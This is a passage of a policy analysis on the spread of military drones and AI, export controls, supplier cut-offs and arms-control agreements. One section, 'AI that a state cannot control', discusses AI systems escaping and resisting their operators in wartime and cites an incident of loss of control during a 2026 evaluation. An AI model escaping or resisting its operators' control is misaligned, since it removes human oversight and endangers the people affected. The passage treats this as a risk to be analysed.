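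Larger drones are much harder to pass on. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* reports that a typical package of Turkish TB2s consists of six aircraft with ground control stations, video terminals and support equipment, and that crews need months of training to use it. An armed group that flies aircraft of this size therefore probably has a state's support. Every operator also needs a steady supply of replacements. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month by early 2025, so a single captured stock would not last long in heavy fighting.

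### Has AI spread in this way?

A trained model is easy to copy, but a drone also needs a chip to run it, and someone has to connect the model to the camera and steering. Few armed groups could also collect the recordings needed to retrain the model for their own terrain.

Kempkey and colleagues find that human skill has passed from war zones to armed groups, but AI has not yet. The closest case in Mali involves a great power's own troops. Lewis (2026) reports for Reuters in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* that Russian forces there have begun using the Lancet, a loitering munition. Kempkey and colleagues note that Lancets carry Nvidia modules for recognising targets at the end of their flight. If the ones in Mali have them too, military AI is already in use there, but Mali's army may not control it. In *Russian-Made Shahed-136 Drones Hit Africa’s Sahel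 Conflict*, Diarra (2026) credits Mali's army with strikes by Shahed-type drones in July, but Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026) cites evidence from three investigations that Russians operate the drones.

There is one report of armed groups using AI themselves. In Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, the analyst Rida Lyammouri says that offline AI tools are helping fighters in the Sahel fly drones past detection and jamming. The only tool the article names is an open model from the French company Mistral, which is useful for searching and for writing training material. Such a language model can explain how to deal with jamming, but it does not steer a drone. The report is weak evidence that autonomous weapons have reached the insurgents, but it suggests that they can already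 get technical advice without an internet connection.

### Iran and the Houthis

Iran's arming of the Houthis, the movement that controls north-western Yemen, is one of the best-documented cases of a middle power passing drones to an armed group. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, examined several of the Houthis' Qasef-1 attack drones that Emirati forces had obtained in Yemen, and found that they closely matched an Iranian model, the Ababil. UN experts came to the same conclusion in January 2018, and found that Iran had broken an arms embargo by failing to prevent the transfer. Iran has denied arming the Houthis, who said they had designed the Qasef-1 themselves.

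After the finished drones spread, parts and designs did too. UN experts found small commercial engines from Germany and China in a later Houthi model with a much longer range. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized about 750 tons of Iranian weapons, including hundreds of drone engines. The Houthis can evidently assemble drones, but they still depend on other countries for some of the most important parts.

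The transfers have continued from Yemen to Somalia. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's branch in Somalia are working with the Houthis to develop their own drones. Iran could threaten to stop supplying the Houthis with engines, but it would have much less influence over a Somali group that had learned to make drones from them.

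The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in late 2023, and the United States responded by bombing Yemen. So Iranian weapons in the hands of an armed group drew in a great power, though no other great power fought on the Houthis' side. Most of the drones needed no AI, since they flew to coordinates operators had entered before launch.

### Suppliers on both sides in Sudan

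Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Only the army had an air force when the war began, but outside suppliers have since given both sides drones. The evidence is stronger for some transfers than for others.

| Drone | User | Reported source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajer-6 (Iranian) | Army | Iran | A satellite image from January 2024 showed one at an army air base |
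| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkish) | Army | Egypt or the manufacturer, Baykar | Schwartz and colleagues name Egypt; leaked documents describe a direct sale by Baykar |
| Wing Loong II and FH-95 (Chinese) | RSF | United Arab Emirates | Amnesty International identified a Chinese guided bomb that these drones can carry |
| Mortar-armed drones (Serbian) | RSF | United Arab Emirates | The Africa Center for Strategic Studies reports the transfer |

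Photographs and wreckage can show which drone a side is using, but seldom how it got there. The *Washington Post* published the documents on Baykar's sale in March 2025, the same month that Schwartz and colleagues named Egypt. Both could be right, since the army may have had more than one source. The Emirates deny arming the RSF, but ACLED said in April 2026 that networks linked to the Emirates supplied the group through other countries in the region (The Independent, *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians*, 2026). Before 2024, a Russian company also sold drones to the RSF. Russia then changed sides, and ACLED now lists it among the army's suppliers.

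Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before. The number of attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed nearly four times as many people. UN investigators concluded in September 2026 that foreign weapons and technology had helped both sides to strike deep into civilian areas, as Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*.

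None of this shows that either side uses AI. The Africa Center describes RSF "drone swarm attacks" on the city of El Fasher but gives no evidence that software coordinated the drones, and "swarm" may just mean that many were launched together.

### Do drones make civil wars worse?

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make civil wars more likely to start, more likely to attract foreign intervention and harder to end. Cheap drones give rebels some air power, so a rebellion that once looked hopeless may seem worth trying. Foreign governments can help one side without risking their own pilots. Once both sides have drones overhead, surprise attacks become harder, and the war can settle into a stalemate.

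They also describe the opposite effect, in which a government with drones may detect a rebellion early and stop it. China uses drones to watch the Uyghur population in Xinjiang, but it has also interned people there on a huge scale, so the absence of a revolt is weak evidence that the drones prevented one. In January 2024, Congo's army used a drone strike to try to stop the revival of M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports. The strike killed M23's intelligence chief and many of its fighters, but the rebellion kept growing. Clear successes would also be hard to find, because a rebellion that a government stops at the planning stage may never appear in a list of wars.

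The number of armed groups with drones has grown. Six launched a drone attack in 2018 and 91 did so in 2023. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) gives a figure of 469, but this can't be compared with those yearly counts because it includes every group that used drones at least once in five years, including gangs and cartels. Of the 469, 58 used drones in an attack for the first time in 2025. Counts of attacks can also differ widely. For Colombia in 2025, ACLED recorded 149 by armed groups while the defence ministry recorded 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

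It is much harder to show that drones caused any of these wars. Syria's civil war began in 2011, eight years before the rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham first attacked with drones. Myanmar's rebels took up arms after a military coup in 2021 and built most of their drones later. Drones may have kept both rebellions going, but they cannot explain why either began.

The evidence on foreign intervention is better. Schwartz and colleagues compare M23's failed rebellion of 2012–13 with its later one, when it had support from Rwandan drones and captured two major cities. But UN experts estimated in 2024 that Rwanda also had 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers in eastern Congo, and a government willing to send that many troops did not need drones to make intervention safe. China's role in Myanmar is a better example of drones making intervention safer. China has been reluctant to commit troops but has supplied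 the military government with drones. Arnold, in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, describes this as fairly light involvement that China can plausibly deny.

Drones do not always make wars longer, either. In Ethiopia, the government had foreign drones and its Tigrayan opponents had none. The Africa Center credits drones with helping the government push back an army that had come within 200 kilometres of the capital, which led to a ceasefire in 2022, though Schwartz and colleagues suggest that drones made the same government less willing to negotiate. In Libya, Turkish drones helped defeat an assault on Tripoli in 2020, but the attackers had drones and foreign backers of their own, and the country is still divided. Similarly, one-sided access to drones helped produce a quick victory in Nagorno-Karabakh, while shared access helped produce a stalemate in Ukraine.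 One-sided access may not last long in civil wars. Ethiopian rebels reportedly used drones in an attack on the capital in October 2026.

Foreign backing is the main reason it is hard to tell whether drones prolong civil wars. Rich sponsors supply money, fuel and rifles as well as drones, and foreign intervention tends to prolong civil wars with or without drones. The Modern War Institute, in *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises*, says that drones have not dramatically shifted the balance for African armies. This is consistent with drones causing stalemates, but also with drones making little difference. A better test would compare wars with similar foreign support, some with drones and some without. Schwartz and colleagues don't attempt this, so their argument about the length of wars is plausible but unproven, and their argument about how wars start is weaker still.

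### From a local war to a great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars outside the great powers make a war between great powers more likely. They include civil wars, proxy wars and wars in which a great power fights a smaller state. Their first model follows a war through a series of steps:

*expected great-power wars* = *N* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

- *N* is the number of smaller wars each year that could plausibly attract great powers, for example because of an alliance or valuable resources.
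- *I* is the share of those wars in which great powers support opposite sides.
- *E* is the chance that this involvement creates a direct confrontation between them.
- *D* is the chance that they defuse the confrontation in time.

Because the formula includes *N*, the frequency of smaller wars, it gives the expected number of great-power wars per year. Kempkey and colleagues call the result the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war, which can't be quite right, because that probability doesn't depend on how often smaller wars occur.

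All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | *N* | *I* | *E* | *D* | Great-power wars to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20% | 5% | 90% | One in 100 years |
| AI worsens every step after a war begins | 10 | 30% | 10% | 80% | One in 17 years |
| The same, but AI improves crisis communication | 10 | 30% | 10% | 95% | One in 67 years |
| Deniable drones bring more involvement but less escalation | 10 | 30% | 3% | 90% | One in 111 years |

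In the second row, moderate changes at three steps multiply into a sixfold increase. The last row reflects an objection that Kempkey and colleagues raise themselves, that governments often use proxies to avoid fighting each other. Russia relied on proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the major escalation came in 2022, when it abandoned that approach and invaded. If drones make involvement easier to deny, more great powers may get involved but be less likely to fight each other.

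The historical figures behind the model do not exactly measure its inputs. One study of 58 cases found that great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to deter an opponent 41.4 per cent of the time. That figure is not an estimate of *E*, because an attack on an ally can happen without a war between great powers.

The second model is about wars that make the whole world more dangerous without drawing great powers directly into them:

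*expected great-power wars* = *M* × *C* × *W*

Here *C* is the number of great-power crises each year that would occur anyway, *W* is the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and *M* is a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. If *M* is 1, smaller wars have no effect. With invented figures of one crisis every two years and a 1 per cent chance of war in each, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year if *M* is 1 and 0.7 per cent if *M* is 1.4.

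Smaller wars could raise *M* by changing alliances, as when military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. They could also raise it by serving as test sites for weapons. A Ukrainian system called Avengers uses machine vision to flag about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and other countries can see such software in use and want their own. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because the war in Ukraine seems to favour the defender.

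Adding the results of the two models would count some of the danger twice, because the models share five causes: unreliable information, shorter decision times, great powers' fear of each other, the spread of military capabilities and the weakening of international norms. For example, the spread of drones to more rebel groups may cause more wars that attract great powers in the first model and increase instability everywhere in the second. But the causes may also reinforce each other, which neither model includes. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that smaller wars raise the risk than they are about the size of the increase, which they accept may be small.

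The models also do not treat middle powers as a separate category of sponsor. Iran, Turkey, Egypt and the Emirates have all helped supply drones to Sudan. A clash between two of them would not count as a great-power war, though for most of their neighbours it would be the more immediate danger. Ukraine's campaign against Russia in Africa is another example. In November 2026, Ukraine opened a new front in a third country when it used naval drones to sink a Russian warship in a Libyan port.

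### Why no proxy war became a superpower war

The Cold War is the strongest evidence against the first model. The United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides in dozens of wars, and none of these became a direct war between them.

Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but the superpowers managed it. In the model, *E* could have been large as long as *D* was close to 100 per cent. They note that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. At one American missile base, a rushed alert left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles without authority. On this account, the superpowers avoided war because they had reliable ways to talk, hours to decide, some distance from the forces they sponsored, and a shared understanding of what could trigger a nuclear response. AI might weaken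 each of these. For example, autonomous weapons could attack a great power's troops by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder for leaders to work out what had happened.

This reply is reasonable but hard to test. False alarms and poorly guarded missiles show that nuclear forces were dangerous, not that proxy wars were close to spreading. The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is also consistent with quite different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40 proxy wars. If each had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that none did. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that none did would be only about 1 per cent. The record therefore makes a high risk per war unlikely but does not rule out a small one, and a small risk adds up if such wars become more common.

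The count of zero civil wars growing into great-power wars also depends on which countries are considered great powers. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea for almost three years, so if China was already a great power in 1950, at least one civil war became a great-power war. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots over Korea, but they did so in secret, and Washington kept quiet about it. That supports the idea that deniability limits escalation, at least when both sides want to limit it.

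Kempkey and colleagues name the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan as the places to watch now. The South China Sea is the most convincing example, because the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines, whose ships already clash with Chinese ones. India and Pakistan had opposing great-power patrons in 1971, although Kempkey and colleagues say this is happening now for the first time. That year the United States sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal in support of Pakistan, and the Soviet Union, which backed India, sent warships after it. During the two countries' drone and missile exchanges in 2025, the United States pressed both sides to stop.

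### AI that a state cannot control

Kempkey and colleagues' most tentative argument is that war could lead governments to use AI they cannot control, meaning systems that act largely by themselves and pursue goals their operators cannot reliably predict, limit or override. A government that is losing a war might put a powerful system into service before engineers have made it safe. If the war has also killed or scattered its officials, the government might give the system access to secret information and let it issue orders without approval. Mistakes would then be harder to notice, and harder to trace in a war zone where several countries' systems were interacting.

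The argument depends on several conditions:

1. Middle powers or armed groups can get AI systems capable enough to pose this danger.
2. Making a system safer also makes it slower, less capable or less independent.
3. Leaders fear defeat more than they fear an unpredictable system.
4. The software replaces the people who would supervise it, instead of helping them.

The second condition clearly holds for some weapons, since waiting for a person's approval takes time. It holds less clearly for advanced AI in general, because a system that follows instructions reliably is also more useful. The third condition may or may not hold. Israel's army seems to have tolerated Lavender's errors, but a program that misidentifies people is very different from one that resists its operators.

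AI can escape its operators' control in peacetime too. The recent incidents cited by Kempkey and colleagues include one in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating a model. But war could make such an incident harder to stop. If the system ran on computers in a city under bombardment, the engineers who understood it might be unable to reach them. And a government that relied on it to direct air defences might refuse to switch it off during an air raid.

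## Can suppliers and agreements reduce the risks?

Chinese drones reportedly reached Sudan's RSF through the Emirates, and China now has little say over how the RSF uses them. A supplier has more influence before the first sale. It can withhold a technology, supply it under certain conditions, or leave other states to build their own. Governments can also agree on how to use the weapons, whoever made them.

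### What export controls can reach

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They work best on things that few companies make and nobody can easily copy, which is true of only some of the technology behind military AI.

| What the buyer needs | Can a government stop the sale? | Can the supplier stop it working later? | Way round |
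|---|---|---|---|
| Large armed drone | Yes | Slowly, by withholding spare parts and updates | Another supplier |
| Advanced AI chips | Mostly | Rarely | Smuggling, or renting computers abroad |
| Hosted AI model | Yes | Yes, within minutes | A downloadable model |
| Satellite link | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Software that works without a link |
| Open-weight AI model | Not after publication | No | None needed |
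| Commercial drone parts | Seldom | No | None needed |

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer can forbid military use but can't enforce the ban. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work, although its licence prohibited military use.

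Controls on chips can slow a state that wants to train a very large model, because the state needs thousands of advanced chips and will struggle to buy that many in secret. They do much less to keep AI out of drones, because a drone needs only one small module of a kind also used in commercial robots. Russia's V2U and Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules despite American restrictions on sales to Russia.

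### Gaps in the rules for drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is one of two international arrangements that coordinate national export controls. It began in 1987 as a response to the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and it has 35 members. Members promise to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have much more discretion over those that fly as far with a smaller load.

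The TB2 cruises at about 130 kilometres an hour for up to 27 hours, so it could cover some 3,500 kilometres. But it carries only about 150 kilograms, so Turkey, a member, can export it without breaking its promise. A small attack quadcopter's range is too short for either rule to apply. Neither rule depends on whether a person or a computer chooses the target.

China, Israel, Iran and Pakistan are not members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, though Israel has promised to follow its guidelines and China says it applies similar limits. The United States has also loosened its interpretation of the guidelines. In 2020 it stopped applying the strictest rule to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and in 2025 it decided to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of fighter jets.

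The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and India, but not China, Israel, Iran or Pakistan. Its list covers civilian drones that can fly beyond their operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can handle strong gusts, so it leaves out a hobby drone with a 20-minute battery. It also exempts software published for anyone to use, which generally includes open-weight models. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and changes to the list require consensus, which has been hard to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine.

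SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* concludes that these arrangements cover only part of the problem and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones. It also notes that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. Stricter rules could cover the large attack drones that current arrangements miss. But a rule on small drones broad enough to stop fighters in Mali from buying quadcopters would also stop farmers and photographers from buying them.

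### What happened to Starlink near Crimea

The best-known case of a supplier restraining a military operation involved satellite internet rather than AI. In 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards Russian warships in Crimea, relying on Starlink, which is run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink's antennas let operators steer the drones and identify targets by video, as the analyst Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

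Accounts of why this happened changed several times within a week in September 2023. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to the port of Sevastopol. Isaacson then accepted that he had misunderstood (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail*). He now wrote that the policy of blocking attacks on Crimea predated that night, but that the Ukrainians had not known about it.

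If the corrected account is right, Musk declined to connect the drones rather than cutting them off in the middle of the attack. It is less clear whether coverage had ever been on. Musk said it had not, but according to the corrected passage in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, he disabled it before the attack began.

His reasons are also uncertain. At first he said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A few days later he added that American sanctions barred the company from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president to switch the service on. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions applied and had received no answer when it published. Both reasons could be true, but the first would mean that a businessman judged the risk of nuclear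 war for himself, while the second would mean that he followed his government's rules.

Musk thought he had prevented a dangerous escalation. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Musk had let the Russian fleet survive to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Later events give Podolyak some support. When Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with drones in October 2022, Russia suspended its part in a grain-export deal for a few days but did not use nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that Musk was wrong, because a raid that sank most of the fleet might have provoked a stronger response.

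A second incident in 2022, if it happened, was more clearly a shutdown. Three unnamed sources cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* said Musk had coverage cut near Beryslav while Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces and retake Ukrainian territory. SpaceX disputes the report, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

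In October 2026 Starlink stopped working for ten days on Ukrainian equipment moving faster than 160 kilometres an hour, reportedly to press Ukraine to end its long-range strikes on Russia's oil industry. But the limit also kept Ukraine from using Starlink to intercept jet-powered Russian drones. A supplier that wants to block attacks but allow defence can't do so with a speed limit, because the limit applies both to drones attacking refineries and to drones intercepting other drones.

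Cut-offs like these also give armies a reason to want more autonomy. A sea drone that could recognise warships by itself would not have needed Starlink for the last part of its journey. If suppliers often use communication links to restrain their customers, those customers will move more of the decision-making onto the weapon itself, where neither the supplier nor their own commanders can interrupt it.

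### The cut-off of June 2026

Hosted AI models give suppliers similar control. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The order came on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

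OpenAI also held back its newest model, GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy and colleagues write in one passage that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company and in another that the government barred a public release. Lawfare describes a government request, so the administration probably pressured OpenAI without formally banning the release.

A 19-day interruption, though short for most businesses, is far longer than the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which lasted four days. The immediate military harm from such a cut-off would probably be to cyber defence, because the best models for finding flaws in a network run on remote servers, whereas drone guidance software can run on the drone itself. If downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by about four months, a state cut off for 19 days loses about a sixth of its head start in repairing those flaws over anyone using downloadable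 models.

Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios that depend on how fast the most advanced AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap or open alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies have models with military and hacking abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and national security agencies push to limit who can use these models. The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", have slower progress, a smaller gap or both.

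The size of the gap seems to matter more for military dependence than the speed. If the gap is small, an army that loses access to a hosted model can switch to one it runs itself and lose little. If it is large, the army has no adequate substitute, and its rival may still have access to the hosted model.

Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for supply-chain chokepoints they could control, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines. That could discourage Washington from cutting them off. It would help much less once a crisis had begun, because withholding machines or memory chips takes months to hurt an economy, while an army that loses its targeting software is weaker the same day.

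A supplier can also degrade a service without withdrawing it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows a model's responses, makes it less accurate or substitutes an older version. Gupta gives no case of a provider doing this to an army's AI. Hidden degradation could be more dangerous than an open cut-off, because officers who don't know the model has become worse will keep trusting it.

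### Withhold, attach conditions or stand aside

Withholding a weapon works only if other suppliers withhold it too. In the 2010s the United States refused to sell armed drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and all three bought Chinese ones. The refusals may have delayed the three countries a little, but they also left Washington with no say over training and use. Withholding is more likely to work for hosted models and for the machines that make advanced chips, because they have few sellers.

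A supplier that sells with conditions keeps some of that influence. It can require testing and training, forbid resale, and ask for records of how the buyer uses a system, but enforcement usually comes late. In October 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Turkey fitted to TB2 drones. Canada later concluded that the cameras' use in the war had broken Turkey's assurances. The drones already delivered kept flying, and Turkey switched to a Turkish-made camera.

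Suppliers also attach conditions for reasons other than safety. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes a strategy in which great powers use export approvals to build alliances and shut their rivals out of markets. A buyer can meet such conditions by staying loyal, even if it uses the technology carelessly. Some restrictions may even make accidents harder to prevent, if the buyer needs the supplier's permission to fix a fault. According to Gupta, France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer of the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French permission for any major change.

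Companies can also set conditions, but these are weaker than a government's. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI stepped in within hours. The two companies' terms may have differed less than that suggests, but a customer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can often find another.

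Gupta wants contracts to make providers disclose any significant change in how a model performs, which is clearly useful because an army needs to retest a model that has changed. Gupta also wants contracts to forbid providers from withdrawing a service during a war. That would protect a state that had just invaded its neighbour as much as a state under attack. A contract is also unlikely to hold against an order from the provider's own government, like the one Anthropic received in June.

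Gupta points out that if both sides in a border war rented computers from Amazon, the company's decisions about service could help determine who won, and no international rule would require it to be neutral. Suppliers can also withhold information. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, agreed in 2026 to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Rivals that rely on commercial images to check that no attack is coming could lose them when they are most anxious.

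States can try to avoid depending on foreign suppliers by building their own systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own. India's national AI programme has more than 38,000 advanced chips, all foreign, and South Korea's $75 billion programme trains its models on Nvidia hardware. Chatham House considers foreign open models a much better basis for national systems than foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

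Other writers recommend partial independence. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests four strategies, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and siding with one of the two AI superpowers. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) thinks Britain can develop its own military AI without giving up its alliance with the United States.

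The obstacle is lower for weapons than these assessments suggest. Ukraine built drones that track a vehicle through the last few hundred metres of their flight without needing one of the world's best AI models. States can already make small autonomous drones without anyone's permission, so suppliers have little control over them. A state that builds its own system also understands it better and can repair it faster, which should prevent some accidents. But no supplier can restrain that state in a crisis, and it may start exporting, as Turkey did.

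Attaching conditions to supply therefore seems the best choice for large systems that need years of support, provided the supplier uses those conditions to require testing and training. Withholding makes more sense for a few capabilities that are both dangerous and hard to copy, such as the strongest hacking models, though neither approach does much about cheap drones.

### Promises about responsible use

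Agreements between governments can cover weapons that no supplier controls. The broadest so far are voluntary, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, test each system for clearly defined uses, and train personnel to understand its limits, including the risk of automation bias. They also promise to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

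Nearly 60 states have endorsed the declaration, including Australia, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran have not. The declaration has no inspections or penalties. Before finalising the text, the United States removed a commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Middle powers have led a series of summits called Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Netherlands started the series in 2023, South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each produced a document that asks armed forces, among other things, to use AI in line with the laws of war. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two documents, but only 35 endorsed the third, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The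 United States and China did not endorse the third document.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall to strained relations between Washington and its allies. Governments unsure where they stand with a great power hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. They still advise middle powers to continue whether or not the great powers take part. They also suggest that REAIM take over some of the practical training "previously done" under the Political Declaration, which implies that the work there has lapsed.

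That training may help more than the signed promises. Countries new to military AI that have few engineers would benefit if experienced armies shared their test methods and accident reports, which they can do without a treaty. The promises change nothing between India and Pakistan, or between Israel and Iran, where the danger seems greatest, unless both sides join and keep them.

### Two more years in Geneva

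The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The *Rolling text* (2025) of their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Targeting software such as Lavender would fall outside this description, since a person approves each target. The draft also covers human judgement and control, and limits on transfers.

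The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a United Nations meeting. They agreed on possible elements of an "instrument" but did not settle whether it would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, a leading exporter of armed drones, called the elements a solid basis for further work but supported the report only on a particular understanding of them.

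In November the parties had to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

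Because the convention works by consensus, any one party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning, the draft still called for the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though in this account only Russia held out at the end.

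The decision doesn't require any state to change its weapons. Its main value is that the group still includes India, Pakistan, Israel, Turkey and all three great powers. Some observers want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the group, as others did for landmines in 1997. Those states could finish sooner and agree on stricter rules, but the countries with the most autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Even if every state joined a treaty, inspectors couldn't see whether a drone's software was set to choose its own targets.

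### How an incidents agreement would work

Rules on behaviour avoid this difficulty, because a rival can see what a drone does even if it can't see the software. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of near-collisions between their navies. It told crews how to behave near each other but did not limit how many ships either side had. It banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea, use agreed signals, and share information about collisions. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

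Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Between two neighbours with a disputed border, it might work like this:

1. **Notice.** Before a test or a large exercise, each state gives the other the dates, the area and the type of aircraft. It doesn't have to reveal any software.
2. **Conduct.** Autonomous aircraft stay a fixed distance from the border, carry a signal that identifies them as uncrewed, and don't make attack runs at the other side's forces. If they lose contact with their operators, they turn back or land.
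3. **Communication.** If one strays, its owner calls a duty officer on the other side at once. The owner explains where the aircraft is heading and whether it is armed, and agrees that the other side may shoot it down.
4. **Investigation.** The state that recovers the wreckage preserves it, and the owner hands over flight records and the orders it gave. Officers from both sides then examine them together.

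The call is the most urgent step, but it helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a drone cross the border and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack has begun. It knows that its rival calls after 90 per cent of accidents, but also calls to claim an accident after 30 per cent of attacks. A call lowers the government's estimate to 25 per cent, below the 40 per cent at which the state in the earlier example strikes. Silence raises it to 88 per cent. If the rival were as likely to call after an attack as after an accident, a call would not change the estimate.

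The agreement therefore makes an unreported stray drone more alarming. An owner that doesn't know its drone has strayed could cause a crisis, so both sides would need to track their own aircraft reliably.

Drone incidents would be harder to investigate than ship collisions, which leave physical damage, because a drone's flight record is a computer file that its owner can edit. A drone could send a digital fingerprint of its record to a neutral body every few minutes, which would let investigators check that nobody had changed the file. Even then, the file might show that the software had labelled a lorry as a missile launcher without showing why.

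### Did the naval agreement work?

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported in 1985 that the US and Soviet navies had more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s, but only about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Relations between the superpowers were poor in the early 1980s, so friendlier politics alone can't explain the improvement. However, the two figures may not count the same kinds of incident, and crews had gained experience. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

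The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the Americans insisted on crossing. An incidents agreement that sets rules for ships to pass each other safely can't settle a dispute over who has the right to be there.

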